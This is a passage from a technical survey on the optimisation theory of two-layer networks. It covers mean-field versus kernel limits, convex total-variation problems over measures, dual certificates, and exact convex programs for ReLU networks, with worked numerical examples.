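The gap overstates the value of feature learning, because the linearised networks didn't fit their training data. Some eigenvalues of their kernels were so small that training made little progress in the corresponding directions. Chizat and colleagues cite two results obtained without data augmentation. A linearised network with a better-conditioned architecture reached 77.4%, and a method with fixed random features reached 84.2%. Well-chosen fixed features therefore came within six points of the trained VGG-11.

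Feature learning made a clearer difference in two tasks that depend on transfer learning. Yang and Hu computed the infinite-width limits for word embeddings and for recognising handwritten characters from a few examples. On both tasks, the feature-learning limit beat the tangent kernel and also finite networks, which approached it as they widened. The kernel's word embeddings were essentially random, because training hardly changes the hidden layer in the kernel limit.

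For some targets, kernel methods do as well as mean-field training. Learning a linear function of the inputs takes on the order of $d$ examples in either regime, and kernel methods can learn $z_1z_2z_3$ from about $d^3$ examples, which matches the lower bound. Abbe and colleagues also note that Geiger and co-authors found the tangent kernel competitive on several tasks in earlier experiments.

Training the hidden weights can even increase test error. *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (Demir and Doğan, 2026) studies averaged two-layer networks whose target depends on a few directions. In its simulations with ReLU neurons, freezing the directions of the weights' components outside the relevant subspace gave a lower test error than training them. The simulations use one example per step and, in mean-field terms, a step size of order $1/d$. The mean-field approximation requires much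 smaller steps, so here the noise from individual examples doesn't average out and accumulates in the irrelevant directions. Freezing these components' directions isn't a practical training method, because it requires knowing the relevant subspace in advance.

### A Bayesian equivalence between infinite and polynomial width

The staircase theorem concerns a special family of targets. *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (Vaintrob and Hänni, 2026) gives a more general answer for Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network learns by updating a prior distribution over all weights, here Gaussian, instead of following a gradient. The update multiplies the probability of each setting of the weights by $e^{-N\bar\beta\hat L}$, where $\hat L$ is the training loss and $\bar\beta$ controls how strongly the data count. Predictions come from the resulting posterior distribution.

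Consider a family of targets on $d$ inputs of $\pm1$, one for each $d$, and networks of a fixed depth with mean-field scaling. The theorem states that the following are equivalent:

- The infinitely wide network learns the targets from a number of examples polynomial in $d$.
- A network of some polynomial width learns them from polynomially many examples.
- Some network with polynomial width and polynomially large weights computes them up to a small error.

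Infinite width therefore does not change what the network can learn from polynomially many examples. This equivalence does not hold in the kernel limit, because small networks can compute parities, but kernel methods need more than polynomially many examples to learn them when the number of relevant inputs grows with $d$.

The proof measures a target's complexity by the prior probability that a random network of width $N$ fits it to a given accuracy. This probability behaves like $e^{-Ns}$, where $s$ is the target's reduced entropy. With $s=5$ and 1,000 neurons, it is about $e^{-5000}$. The posterior can still concentrate on networks that fit the target, because its weighting factor is also exponential in $N$. The theorem's three conditions hold exactly when $s$ is polynomial in $d$.

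Vaintrob and Hänni start with a small network that computes the target and build a wide one by replacing each neuron with many near-copies. Only a polynomial number of quantities per neuron have to lie near prescribed values, and the rest can stay random, so $s$ is polynomial.

In the other direction, the argument starts from an infinitely wide network with small $s$ and samples polynomially many of its neurons. The data strongly affect only a few directions in the space of neuron outputs, and the sampled neurons preserve those. In all other directions, fresh noise from the prior replaces the original values with little effect on the output. The small network agrees closely with the infinite one on every input, including those outside the training set. Since there are comparatively few distinguishable networks of that size, a network that fits polynomially many examples well also fits new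 ones well.

The equivalence assumes uniformly distributed Boolean inputs and a bounded, Lipschitz activation, which excludes the ReLU. Its bounds are polynomial only at fixed depth, because the exponents grow with the number of layers. For example, a bound of $1000^L$ for $L$ layers would be a million for two layers and $10^{30}$ for ten.

Vaintrob and Hänni also don't claim that any training algorithm finds the posterior, and this matters for parities. A two-layer network with about $d$ neurons can compute any parity, so the Bayesian network learns them all from polynomially many examples. But Abbe and colleagues recall that no statistical-query algorithm can learn parities of growing degree with polynomially many queries of polynomial precision. These algorithms use only approximate averages over the data, and they include gradient descent on the expected loss with limited precision.

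## Can the convex problem over measures be solved directly?

A direct method optimizes over the measure, whereas gradient descent only moves neurons. Some direct methods are guaranteed to converge, but each step must search all possible hidden weights for the most useful neuron. This search is NP-hard for ReLU and threshold neurons, meaning a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly.

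### The total-variation problem

The unknown is a signed measure $\mu$ on the hidden weights $v$, and the objective is

$$J(\mu)=\tfrac12\sum_{j=1}^n\bigl(y_j-f(x_j;\mu)\bigr)^2+\lambda\,|\mu|(\mathcal V),\qquad f(x;\mu)=\int_{\mathcal V}\varphi_v(x)\,\mu(dv).$$

Both terms are convex in $\mu$. Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, not a noise level. For ReLU neurons, $\mathcal V$ is the unit sphere in the space of hidden weights, including the threshold, and weight decay is equivalent to the same penalty.

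The running example has two inputs, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, both with target 1, and uses ReLU neurons without thresholds. A neuron whose weight vector points at angle $\theta$ outputs $\max(0,\cos\theta)$ on the first input and $\max(0,\sin\theta)$ on the second. Two neurons at 0° and 90° can fit one example each, for a total variation of 2. A single neuron at 45° outputs $1/\sqrt2$ on both inputs, so it fits both examples with an output weight of only $\sqrt2$. For $\lambda=0.1$, the optimum is this single neuron with output weight $\sqrt2-0.1\approx1.314$, which gives $J\approx0.136$.

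### Why $n$ neurons are enough

The problem has infinitely many unknowns, but with $n$ training examples it always has a solution with at most $n$ neurons. Each neuron's outputs on the training inputs form a vector of $n$ numbers. If a network has more than $n$ neurons, these vectors are linearly dependent, so we can change the output weights in some direction without changing the network's outputs on the training data. We move in this direction or the opposite one, whichever doesn't increase the total variation, until some output weight reaches zero. We then remove that neuron and repeat until at most $n$ neurons remain. Bach obtains the result for arbitrary measures from Carathéodory's theorem, which bounds the number of points needed to express a point of a convex set. Bengio and colleagues had proved a bound of $n+1$ neurons for the hinge loss, a common loss for classification.

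Kernel methods have a similar result, the representer theorem. With the squared penalty of $\mathcal F_2$, the best function is a linear combination of the $n$ functions $k(x_1,\cdot),\dots,k(x_n,\cdot)$. The inputs determine these functions, so we only have to find the $n$ coefficients, which for the squared loss solve a linear system. In the total-variation problem we know only that some $n$ neurons suffice, and we still have to find their hidden weights.

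### Adding one neuron at a time

The algorithm of Bengio and colleagues builds the network step by step:

1. Compute the residuals $r_j=y_j-f(x_j)$ of the current network.
2. Find the hidden weights $v$ whose neuron correlates most strongly with them, by maximising $\bigl|\sum_jr_j\varphi_v(x_j)\bigr|$.
3. If this maximum is no larger than $\lambda$, stop. The network is globally optimal.
4. Otherwise, add the neuron and re-fit all the output weights. This is a convex problem with finitely many unknowns.

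In the example, the empty network has residuals $(1,1)$. The correlation $\cos\theta+\sin\theta$ is largest at 45°, so the first search finds the right neuron. After re-fitting, the largest correlation is exactly $0.1$, and the algorithm stops.

Boosting, a standard way to combine many simple predictors, also looks for the function that best matches the current errors. The usual version keeps the earlier weights fixed and chooses only the new one. The Frank–Wolfe algorithm, also called conditional gradient, instead limits the measure's total variation to $\delta$. At step $t$, it multiplies the existing output weights by $1-\rho$ and gives the new neuron an output weight of $\pm\rho\delta$, with $\rho=2/(t+1)$.

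This step moves along a mixture of two measures, so linear convexity is enough to guarantee progress. In the toy problem where gradient descent got stuck, a single search would find the missing neuron on the negative side.

If every neuron's mean squared output is at most $r^2$, the average squared error after $t$ steps is within a constant times $r^2\delta^2/t$ of the best value for total variation $\delta$. This bound, which Bach reviews along with its variants, does not explicitly involve the input dimension or the number of possible neurons. Since each step adds at most one neuron, the algorithm also constructs networks that achieve the $1/N$ squared error of the sampling argument. For losses with kinks, such as the hinge loss, smoothing the loss first gives a slower rate of $1/\sqrt t$.

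These methods have two main origins in machine learning. In 2005, Bengio and colleagues adapted column generation, which solves linear programs with too many variables to list by adding a variable only when it can improve the objective. In *L1 Regularization in Infinite Dimensional Feature Spaces* (2007), Rosset, Swirszcz and colleagues gave an algorithm that tracks the solution as the penalty strength changes. They demonstrated it on penalised splines, where the computation is feasible.

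### Finding the next neuron is hard

The rate assumes that we can carry out the search in step 2. For a threshold neuron, which outputs 1 if its weighted sum is positive and 0 otherwise, this means finding the hyperplane that best separates positive from negative residuals. If half the residuals are $+1$ and half are $-1$, a neuron that misclassifies a fraction $e$ of them has correlation $\tfrac n2(1-2e)$. Bach cites a 2009 theorem by Guruswami and Raghavendra that it is NP-hard to distinguish data that some hyperplane separates almost perfectly from data on which every hyperplane does little better than chance. With 1,000 examples, some neuron could have correlation 490 in the first case, while none exceeds 10 in the second. Even finding a neuron within a constant factor of the best is therefore NP-hard.

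The same hardness holds for ReLU neurons, and Bach describes the search geometrically. Each input, multiplied by the size of its residual, gives a vector $t_j$. For the examples with positive residuals, the sums $\sum_jb_jt_j$ with every $b_j$ between 0 and 1 fill a convex shape called a zonotope. The examples with negative residuals give a second zonotope. The largest correlation equals the Hausdorff distance between the two, which is the greatest distance from any point in either shape to the nearest point in the other. In the example, the first zonotope is a unit square and the second is the origin. The square's farthest corner from the origin is at distance $\sqrt2$, in the direction of 45°.

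Replacing each zonotope with an ellipsoid makes the distance computable in polynomial time. But the approximation can be off by a factor of about $\sqrt d$. When two zonotopes are similar, the distance between them is much smaller than the zonotopes themselves, so the error can be much larger than the distance.

A constant-factor search, which always finds a neuron with at least $1/\kappa$ of the best possible correlation, would have been useful because a modified Frank–Wolfe algorithm using it would do at least as well as the best network of total variation $\delta/\kappa$.

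These are worst-case results, and the search is manageable in low dimension. With two inputs, Bengio and colleagues find the best separating line exactly in about $n^3$ operations by trying every order in which a line can sort the points. In $d$ dimensions the number of operations grows like $n^d\log n$, which is more than $10^{30}$ for 1,000 examples and ten inputs.

In higher dimensions, the usual substitute is to train an ordinary linear classifier on the signs of the residuals, weighted by their sizes. Bengio and colleagues found on a simple two-dimensional dataset that this method could end far from the optimum. When they also used gradient descent to adjust the hidden weights of all existing neurons after each insertion, the result came close to the global optimum, though they could check this only in two dimensions. Chizat likewise notes that moving the neurons considerably improves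 these algorithms in practice, although it makes each step non-convex.

### Fixing the hidden weights in advance

We can avoid the search by choosing $m$ hidden weight vectors beforehand, on a grid or at random, and training only the output weights. The problem is then a lasso with $m$ unknowns, and standard solvers find its global minimum. But the solution is only the best measure supported on the chosen points. In the example, if the grid contains just 0° and 90°, each neuron gets output weight 0.9 and the objective is 0.19, compared with 0.136 for the single neuron at 45°.

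In high dimension, the chosen points are almost always far from the neurons we need. A random direction in 100 dimensions has about a 1 in 20 million chance of lying within 60° of a given one. Chizat estimates that discretised convex methods need computation of order $\epsilon^{-d}$ to reach accuracy $\epsilon$, where $d$ is the dimension of the space of hidden weights. For $d=5$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, this is $10^{10}$.

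Under his non-degeneracy assumptions, the computation needed for gradient descent on moving particles grows only like $\log(1/\epsilon)$. His guarantee requires a number of particles that is exponential in $d$ but doesn't grow as the accuracy improves, so moving the particles avoids the need for a fine grid.

Chizat and Bach compared training only the output weights with training the output weights and moving the particles. They ran both methods from the same starting particles on the five-spike problem and the 100-dimensional teacher networks mentioned earlier, with both ReLU and sigmoid neurons. Training only the output weights is a convex problem, so its final loss depends on the particles and not on the optimiser.

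A slight excess of moving particles was usually enough, but fixed particles did far worse even in very large numbers. Chizat and Bach consider an exponential number of fixed particles unavoidable. However, the targets favoured moving particles, because a few neurons could represent each target exactly.

Fixed features do better when the benchmark is a kernel method. Yen, Lin and colleagues (2014), in *Sparse Random Feature Algorithm as Coordinate Descent in Hilbert Space*, draw random features one after another and fit them with an $\ell_1$ penalty. Their predictor comes within $\epsilon$ of the exact kernel method after about $1/\epsilon$ features, whereas the usual sampling analysis gives about $1/\epsilon^2$. For $\epsilon=0.01$, that is 100 features instead of 10,000, up to constants. This is consistent with the exponential scaling above, because matching a kernel predictor is easier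 than finding the best function in $\mathcal F_1$.

### The dual certificate

The stopping rule in step 3 works because the correlations contain a complete test of optimality. For a measure $\mu$ with residuals $r_j$, define

$$\eta(v)=\sum_{j=1}^nr_j\,\varphi_v(x_j).$$

For a neuron with output weight 1, this is the potential $\Psi$ of the unpenalised loss with its sign reversed. With the penalty added, the earlier expansion of the loss becomes, for any other measure $\nu$,

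$$J(\nu)-J(\mu)=\tfrac12\sum_j\bigl(f(x_j;\nu)-f(x_j;\mu)\bigr)^2+\Bigl[\lambda|\nu|(\mathcal V)-\int\eta\,d\nu\Bigr]-\Bigl[\lambda|\mu|(\mathcal V)-\int\eta\,d\mu\Bigr].$$

Suppose $|\eta(v)|\le\lambda$ for every possible neuron $v$, and that $\eta$ equals $\lambda$ wherever $\mu$ has positive mass and $-\lambda$ wherever it has negative mass. Then the first bracket is non-negative and the second is zero, so no measure has a lower objective than $\mu$. Such an $\eta$ is called a dual certificate.

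Both conditions are also necessary. Otherwise, we could lower the objective by adding a neuron where $|\eta|>\lambda$, or by shrinking the output weight of an active neuron where $\eta$ does not equal $\pm\lambda$ with the correct sign.

The certificate also restricts where the neurons can be. If $\nu$ is another minimiser, the first term of the expansion must be zero, so $\nu$ gives the same outputs on the training data. All minimisers therefore share the same residuals and the same $\eta$, and can have neurons only where $|\eta|=\lambda$. They need not have neurons at every such point.

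In the example, both optimal residuals are $0.1/\sqrt2\approx0.0707$. Between 0° and 90°, the certificate is $0.0707(\cos\theta+\sin\theta)$, which reaches 0.1 only at 45°. Outside this range, it is at most 0.0707. This proves that the single neuron is the unique optimum.

For a network that fails the test, we can still bound its distance from the optimum. For any numbers $p_j$ with $\bigl|\sum_jp_j\varphi_v(x_j)\bigr|\le\lambda$ at every $v$,

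$$\min_\mu J(\mu)\;\ge\;\sum_j\Bigl(y_jp_j-\tfrac12p_j^2\Bigr).$$

Maximising the right-hand side is the dual problem, which has only $n$ unknowns but a constraint for every possible neuron. The network with neurons at 0° and 90° has residuals of 0.1, and $\eta$ equals 0.1 at both neurons but 0.141 at 45°. Shrinking the residuals until the maximum of $|\eta|$ is 0.1 gives $p_j=0.0707$ and a lower bound of 0.136. The network's objective of 0.19 is therefore at most 0.054 above the minimum. In general, computing this bound requires maximising $|\eta|$ over all neurons, which is the same hard search as before.

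### Sparsity and stability of the minimisers

Carathéodory's theorem shows that at least one minimiser has finitely many neurons, but others could have infinitely many. For ReLU networks, *A Dual Certificate Approach to Sparsity in Infinite-Width Shallow Neural Networks* (Del Grande, Brune and Carioni, 2026) proves that every minimiser has finitely many neurons.

The argument uses the shape of the certificate $\eta$. In each region of neurons that are active on the same training examples, $\eta(v)=z\cdot v$, where $z$ is the sum of $r_jx_j$ over those examples. On the unit sphere, $z\cdot v$ has one maximum, at $z/|z|$, and one minimum, at $-z/|z|$. These two points have opposite activation patterns, so $|\eta|$ can reach the bound at most once in each region. The same reasoning applies on the boundaries between regions, where some $v\cdot x_j$ is zero. For a fixed dimension $d$ of the hidden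 weights, any minimiser therefore has at most order $n^d$ neurons.

The minimiser is unique if $|\eta|$ reaches the bound only at the minimiser's neurons and those neurons' output vectors on the training data are linearly independent. The certificate then determines the hidden weights, and the training outputs, which all minimisers share, determine the output weights.

Del Grande and colleagues also study noisy labels, in the limit where the noise and $\lambda$ go to zero and the noise is at most a small multiple of $\lambda$. They assume that the exact fit of smallest total variation satisfies the uniqueness conditions. Once $\lambda$ is small enough, every solution has the same number of neurons as that fit, and its neurons converge to the fit's neurons. If any neurons lie on a boundary between regions, this result requires an additional condition on the certificate. If all the neurons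 lie inside regions and a further rank condition holds, the errors in their output weights and positions are at most proportional to $\lambda$. The rank condition requires at least $d$ training examples per neuron. In the example, the output weight is $\sqrt2-\lambda$ instead of $\sqrt2$, so its error is exactly $\lambda$.

These theorems describe global minimisers but don't show that any algorithm finds them. Del Grande and colleagues trained 100,000 neurons with a gradient-based method and removed those with small output weights during training. With five examples in two dimensions and $\lambda=0.03$, three neurons remained, and the certificate reached its bound at exactly those three. Lowering $\lambda$ left more neurons, but still fewer than 10, the number of regions.

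The solution here came from non-convex training and was then checked using the convex theory. For ReLU neurons, the check only has to test one candidate per region and boundary piece, rather than every point on the sphere. This is easy on a circle, but the number of candidates can grow like $n^d$.

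## How do exact convex programs for finite ReLU networks relate to the mean-field view?

The regions that simplify the certificate check for ReLU neurons also reduce the whole total-variation problem to a finite one. In *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, Pilanci and Ergen (2020) used them to write training with weight decay as a convex program with finitely many unknowns, whose global minimum a standard solver can find. The program and the mean-field view are based on the same problem over measures. The program solves it for one training set, in time that can grow exponentially with the dimension of the data, while mean-field analysis follows gradient descent.

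### From a continuum of neurons to finitely many cones

Put the $n$ training inputs in the rows of a matrix $X$. The neurons here have no thresholds, but adding a constant coordinate to every input supplies them. For each possible activation pattern $i$, let $D_i$ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active example and a 0 for every other example. A neuron with hidden weights $u$ and pattern $i$ has outputs $D_iXu$ on the training set, which are linear in $u$. The weights with this pattern fill the cone

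$$K_i=\{u:(2D_i-I)Xu\ge0\},$$

where $x_j\cdot u$ is non-negative on the active examples and non-positive on the others. The hyperplanes $x_j\cdot u=0$ cut the space of hidden weights into a finite number $P$ of such cones.

Weight decay then lets us merge the neurons within a cone. After the best rescaling, a neuron with output weight $\alpha$ costs $\beta|\alpha||u|$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the weight decay. If $\alpha$ is positive, the vector $v=\alpha u$ lies in the same cone, produces the outputs $D_iXv$ and costs $\beta|v|$. We can replace two such neurons $v$ and $v'$ by $v+v'$. The sum stays in the cone and gives the same total output, and it costs no more because $|v+v'|\le|v|+|v'|$. Neurons with negative output weights merge in the same way into a second vector $w_i$. Two vectors per pattern are therefore enough, and training becomes

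$$\min_{v_i,\,w_i\in K_i}\;\frac12\Bigl|\sum_{i=1}^PD_iX(v_i-w_i)-y\Bigr|^2+\beta\sum_{i=1}^P\bigl(|v_i|+|w_i|\bigr).$$

The objective is convex and the constraints are linear inequalities. The penalty is a group lasso, which sums the unsquared lengths of whole vectors and so tends to set most of the vectors to zero.

Pilanci and Ergen derived the program through duality. The merging argument is closer to the later proof in *The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Regularized Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Wang, Lacotte and Pilanci, 2020).

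To recover a network, we turn each nonzero $v_i$ into a neuron with hidden weights $v_i/\sqrt{|v_i|}$ and output weight $\sqrt{|v_i|}$. Each nonzero $w_i$ becomes a neuron with hidden weights $w_i/\sqrt{|w_i|}$ and output weight $-\sqrt{|w_i|}$. Let $m^*$ be the smallest number of nonzero vectors in any optimal solution. The original non-convex problem has the same minimum as the convex program whenever the network has at least $m^*$ neurons, and $m^*$ is at most $n$ by the previous section's argument for removing surplus neurons.

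### The two-point problem

The toy problem of the earlier sections, with inputs $+1$ and $-1$ and both targets 1, has two activation patterns, one for each sign of the hidden weight. With trainable output weights and weight decay, the program is

$$\min\;\tfrac12(v_1-w_1-1)^2+\tfrac12\bigl(|v_2|-|w_2|-1\bigr)^2+\beta\bigl(v_1+w_1+|v_2|+|w_2|\bigr),$$

with $v_1,w_1\ge0$ and $v_2,w_2\le0$. Negative output weights don't help here, so $w_1=w_2=0$. Each remaining length $z$ minimises $\tfrac12(z-1)^2+\beta z$, which gives $z=1-\beta$ for $\beta<1$.

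The optimal network therefore has two neurons, with hidden weights $\pm\sqrt{1-\beta}$ and both output weights equal to $\sqrt{1-\beta}$. It outputs $1-\beta$ on both inputs and attains an objective value of $2\beta-\beta^2$. For $\beta=0.1$, the outputs are 0.9 and the objective value is 0.19.

The problem over measures gives the same answer. Here a signed measure is just a pair of masses, at $+1$ and $-1$, with objective

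$$\tfrac12(\mu_+-1)^2+\tfrac12(\mu_--1)^2+\beta\bigl(|\mu_+|+|\mu_-|\bigr),$$

and both masses equal $1-\beta$ at the minimum. Both residuals are then $\beta$, so the dual certificate reaches its bound at both neurons and confirms that this is the optimum.

The program doesn't need to search over angles, because the angle is part of an unknown vector $v$ in a convex problem. In the previous section's example with inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the neurons active on both inputs are those with both weights positive. Within that quadrant, the program minimises $\tfrac12|v-(1,1)|^2+\beta|v|$. For $\beta=0.1$ the solution is about $(0.93,0.93)$, which is the single neuron at 45° with output weight 1.314.

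### What the program keeps of a measure

Any probability measure $\rho$ on the output and hidden weights $(a,u)$ of a mean-field network gives a feasible point of the program:

$$v_i=\int_{a>0,\;u\in K_i}a\,u\;\rho(da,du),\qquad w_i=\int_{a<0,\;u\in K_i}|a|\,u\;\rho(da,du),$$

where we assign neurons on a boundary to one of the neighbouring cones. The training outputs are the same, and the penalties satisfy

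$$\frac\beta2\int\bigl(a^2+|u|^2\bigr)\,d\rho\;\ge\;\beta\int|a||u|\,d\rho\;\ge\;\beta\sum_i\bigl(|v_i|+|w_i|\bigr).$$

The first inequality is an equality if $|a|=|u|$ for every neuron. The second is an equality if all neurons with the same pattern and output sign point in the same direction. So the infinitely wide network and the finite program have the same minimum, but the program reduces the measure to $2P$ vectors. It doesn't record how the mass is spread within a cone, although that spread affects where gradient descent goes next.

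### The number of patterns and the cost

If the inputs span a space of dimension $r$, the rank of the data, then

$$P\le2\sum_{k=0}^{r-1}\binom{n-1}{k}\le2r\Bigl(\frac{e(n-1)}{r}\Bigr)^r .$$

With 100 examples, the first bound is 200 for $r=2$ and about $3.8\times10^{12}$ for $r=10$. Both values are far below the $2^{100}$ conceivable lists of active examples, but the $r=10$ case is still too large to be practical.

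The program has $2dP$ unknowns for $d$-dimensional inputs, and Pilanci and Ergen bound the running time of a standard solver by order $d^3r^3(n/r)^{3r}$. This bound is polynomial in $n$ for fixed rank $r$, but for $n=100$ and $d=r=10$ the expression equals $10^{36}$, and doubling the number of examples multiplies it by about a billion.

Finding the next neuron is still hard because there can be exponentially many cones to search. Within one cone, finding the best neuron is easy because a neuron's correlation with the residuals is linear in its weights. Pilanci and Ergen cite a hardness result for networks with as few as two neurons, which implies that no algorithm can avoid an exponential dependence on the dimension unless P = NP.

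Convolutional networks are a favourable case because each filter covers only a small patch of an image. For a 3-by-3 filter on a single-channel image, the patches have rank at most 9 however large the image is. Ergen and Pilanci (2020), in *Implicit Convex Regularizers of CNN Architectures*, obtain exact programs whose computational complexity is exponential only in this rank. For rank 9, however, the complexity bound grows with the 27th power of the number of examples, so doubling the data multiplies the bound by about 130 million.

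Another way to reduce the number of patterns is to compute them from a rank-$k$ approximation of the data. Ergen and Pilanci (2023), in *The Convex Landscape of Neural Networks*, prove that for a loss with slope at most 1, the resulting objective is at most

$$\Bigl(1+\frac{\sigma_{k+1}}{\beta}\Bigr)^2$$

times the optimum, where $\sigma_{k+1}$ is the largest singular value that the approximation discards. This is useful only if $\sigma_{k+1}$ is small compared with the weight decay. In their synthetic test, $\sigma_{k+1}=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, so the guaranteed factor is 121. The actual objective was closer to the optimum than this worst case.

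### Sampling patterns at random

In practice, one draws Gaussian weight vectors, records their patterns and solves the program with those patterns only. This gives an upper bound on the optimum, because it sets the vectors for all other patterns to zero.

Taking $\log(P/\epsilon)/\theta$ samples is enough to collect all $P$ patterns with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, where $\theta$ is the probability of the rarest pattern. In the two-point problem, each pattern has probability one half, so 11 samples are enough to collect them all with probability at least 99%. But $\theta$ is never larger than $1/P$, so this bound is always more than $P$ samples.

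A good solution may need far fewer. Kim and Pilanci (2024), in *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time*, consider Gaussian inputs with a fixed ratio $c=n/d\ge1$. They prove that for large enough $d$, the sampled program's minimum is with high probability at most $C\sqrt{\log 2n}$ times the true one, for some constant $C$. The number of sampled patterns has to be at least half of

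$$\max\bigl(m^*,\;320(\sqrt c+1)^2\log(n/\delta)\bigr),$$

where a smaller $\delta$ makes failure less likely. For 1,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions and $\delta=0.01$, this is about 7,400 patterns out of roughly $10^{301}$. The program is then solvable in polynomial time.

The guarantee relies on Gaussian data and is loose, since $\sqrt{\log2000}$ is about 2.8 even before multiplying by $C$. Kim and Pilanci's experiment was more encouraging. With 300 examples in ten dimensions, there can be about $10^{17}$ patterns, but a relaxation with around 30 neurons optimised the objective well.

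Gradient descent can also supply useful activation patterns for the convex program. Pilanci and Ergen compared three ways of choosing patterns on a two-class subset of CIFAR-10 with 106 images. The best method combined random patterns with those of a network already trained by stochastic gradient descent. Solving the convex program with these patterns gave a lower objective value and a higher test accuracy than the trained network.

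### Several outputs lead to copositive programs

With several outputs, each neuron has a vector of output weights $g$ and contributes $D_iXug^\top$ on the training set. The merging argument fails because the sum of two matrices $ug^\top$ is generally not of that form. Sahiner, Ergen and colleagues (2020), in *Vector-output ReLU Neural Network Problems are Copositive Programs*, instead assign a matrix $V_i$ to each pattern. The penalty on $V_i$ is the smallest total of $|u||g|$ over all ways of writing $V_i$ as a sum of terms $ug^\top$ with $u$ in the cone $K_i$. For $c$ outputs, a width of $nc+1$ is always enough.

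Without the cone constraint, this penalty would be the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values), which is easy to compute. The constraint means the problem involves the convex hull of the matrices $uu^\top$ with $u$ in a cone. If the cone consists of the vectors with no negative entries, this hull is the set of completely positive matrices, and optimisation over it is called copositive programming. Such problems are convex but NP-hard in general, because even testing whether a matrix is completely positive can be intractable.

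For a single output, each cone requires only an easy linear maximisation. For several outputs, the Frank–Wolfe method of Sahiner and colleagues must solve a harder problem for each cone, which takes on the order of $n^r$ operations. They also propose a relaxation that keeps only two properties of the matrices $U$ in the convex hull: $U$ has no negative eigenvalues and $XUX^\top$ has no negative entries. For non-negative vectors, the relaxation is exact in up to four dimensions. In higher dimensions it gives a lower bound, which Sahiner and colleagues often found tight in practice.

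*Exact Convex Reformulations of Linear Neural Networks via Completely Positive Lifting*, by Prakhya and Yurtsever (2026), removes the activation patterns by considering deep networks without an activation function. The size of its program depends only on the numbers of inputs and outputs, not on the depth or the number of examples. With ten inputs and ten outputs, the unknown matrix has 1,201 rows. But a singular value decomposition already solves this training problem, and Prakhya and Yurtsever say the value of their formulation is primarily structural.

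### Stationary points solve smaller convex programs

The convex program also describes the points where gradient descent can stop. At a stationary point, consider the neurons with pattern $i$ and a positive output weight, and let $r$ now be the vector of residuals. Setting the gradient with respect to the hidden weights to zero gives

$$\frac u\alpha=\frac1\beta X^\top D_i\,r .$$

The right-hand side is the same for all of these neurons, so they all point in the same direction. Wang and colleagues prove this for every Clarke stationary point, which generalizes a point of zero gradient to functions with kinks. Neurons exactly on a boundary between cones count as having patterns of their own. Liang and colleagues found that neurons similarly collapse onto a few directions in noisy training as the noise vanishes.

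Merging the aligned neurons gives a global minimum of a smaller convex program, which contains only the patterns present in the network. In the two-point problem, if every hidden weight starts positive and training gets stuck, the smaller program has one pattern and a minimum of $\tfrac12+\beta-\tfrac12\beta^2$. For $\beta=0.1$, this minimum is 0.595, while the full program's minimum is 0.19. The difference of 0.405 is due to the missing pattern.

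This characterisation also applies to bad stationary points. For example, the network with all weights at zero is stationary and solves the program with no patterns. Proving that training succeeds therefore requires showing that the network ends up with a good set of patterns.

Kim and Pilanci do this for Gaussian data by assuming that a random subset of less than half the initial patterns changes during training. The loss at the stationary point is then within the same factor of order $\sqrt{\log n}$ of the minimum. They checked the assumption in experiments on random data and MNIST. The assumption is most natural near the kernel limit, whereas in mean-field training there is no general guarantee that most patterns stay fixed.

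Wang and colleagues also give the full set of global minima when the width is at least $m^*$. Every optimal network comes from a solution of the convex program by permuting neurons or splitting them into aligned copies. In one example with three inputs and $\beta=0.1$, the program's optimum has a single nonzero vector, $(0.86,-0.79)$. Gradient descent with five neurons found several copies of the corresponding neuron in both trials they show.

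They also prove that a width of $n+1+m^*$ rules out spurious valleys when training includes weight decay. Venturi and colleagues showed that $n$ neurons are enough without weight decay.

### The two approaches compared

| | Exact convex program | Mean-field analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Total-variation problem, reduced to two vectors per pattern | Loss as a function of the measure |
| Main guarantee | A convex solver reaches the global minimum | If gradient flow converges from a suitably spread-out start, its limit is a global minimum |
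| Width | At least $m^*$, which is at most $n$ | Infinite, with error bounds for finite networks |
| Weight decay | Essential to the equivalence | Optional in the 2018 theorem |
| Computation | Polynomial in $n$ for fixed rank, exponential in the rank | Cheap steps, but no general bound on their number |
| Data | One finite training set | A training set or a whole distribution |
| Activation | Piecewise linear | Usually smooth, with the ReLU as a difficult case |

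The two approaches agree on the two-point problem when both signs are present at the start. Suppose that every neuron has $a=|u|$, and let $m_-$ be the output on the input $-1$. With weight decay, gradient flow gives

$$\frac{dm_-}{dt}=2\,m_-(1-\beta-m_-),$$

so $m_-$ approaches the program's answer, $1-\beta$, from any positive start. The convex program doesn't depend on the start, because it includes both patterns from the beginning.

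Papers on the exact programs sometimes overstate the contrast with infinite width. The total-variation problem always has a solution with at most $n$ neurons, and Pilanci and Ergen's original derivation uses that fact. Yet Ergen and Pilanci write in their 2023 paper that results for measures "do not apply to finite width neural networks that are used in practice." Wang and colleagues cite Chizat and Bach's 2018 convergence paper when they describe infinite-width training as a regime in which almost no hidden neurons move to learn features. The neurons in Chizat and Bach's theorem do move, so the description fits the kernel limit instead.

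A more important difference is that the convex program depends on a finite dataset. Each new example adds a hyperplane that can split existing cones, so the program changes and usually grows. A continuous distribution of inputs has no finite list of patterns, and the program has no direct counterpart for the expected loss, which the mean-field equation can describe.

Solving the exact convex program gives a global minimiser with a small variation norm, as Bach's generalisation bounds require. But those bounds are most useful in high dimension, where the program is intractable, so it doesn't close the computational gap that Bach identified.

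For networks trained in practice, the convex program is most useful as a reference point. Pilanci and Ergen trained networks with 8, 15 and 50 neurons on five one-dimensional points, running stochastic gradient descent ten times at each width. With 8 neurons, runs got stuck above the program's optimum, and more runs reached it at the two larger widths. The program shows how far each run is from the optimum, but explaining why width helps requires an analysis of the training dynamics. One mean-field explanation is that a wider network is more likely to start with neurons in every region that matters.

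### Sparse recovery and preference fine-tuning

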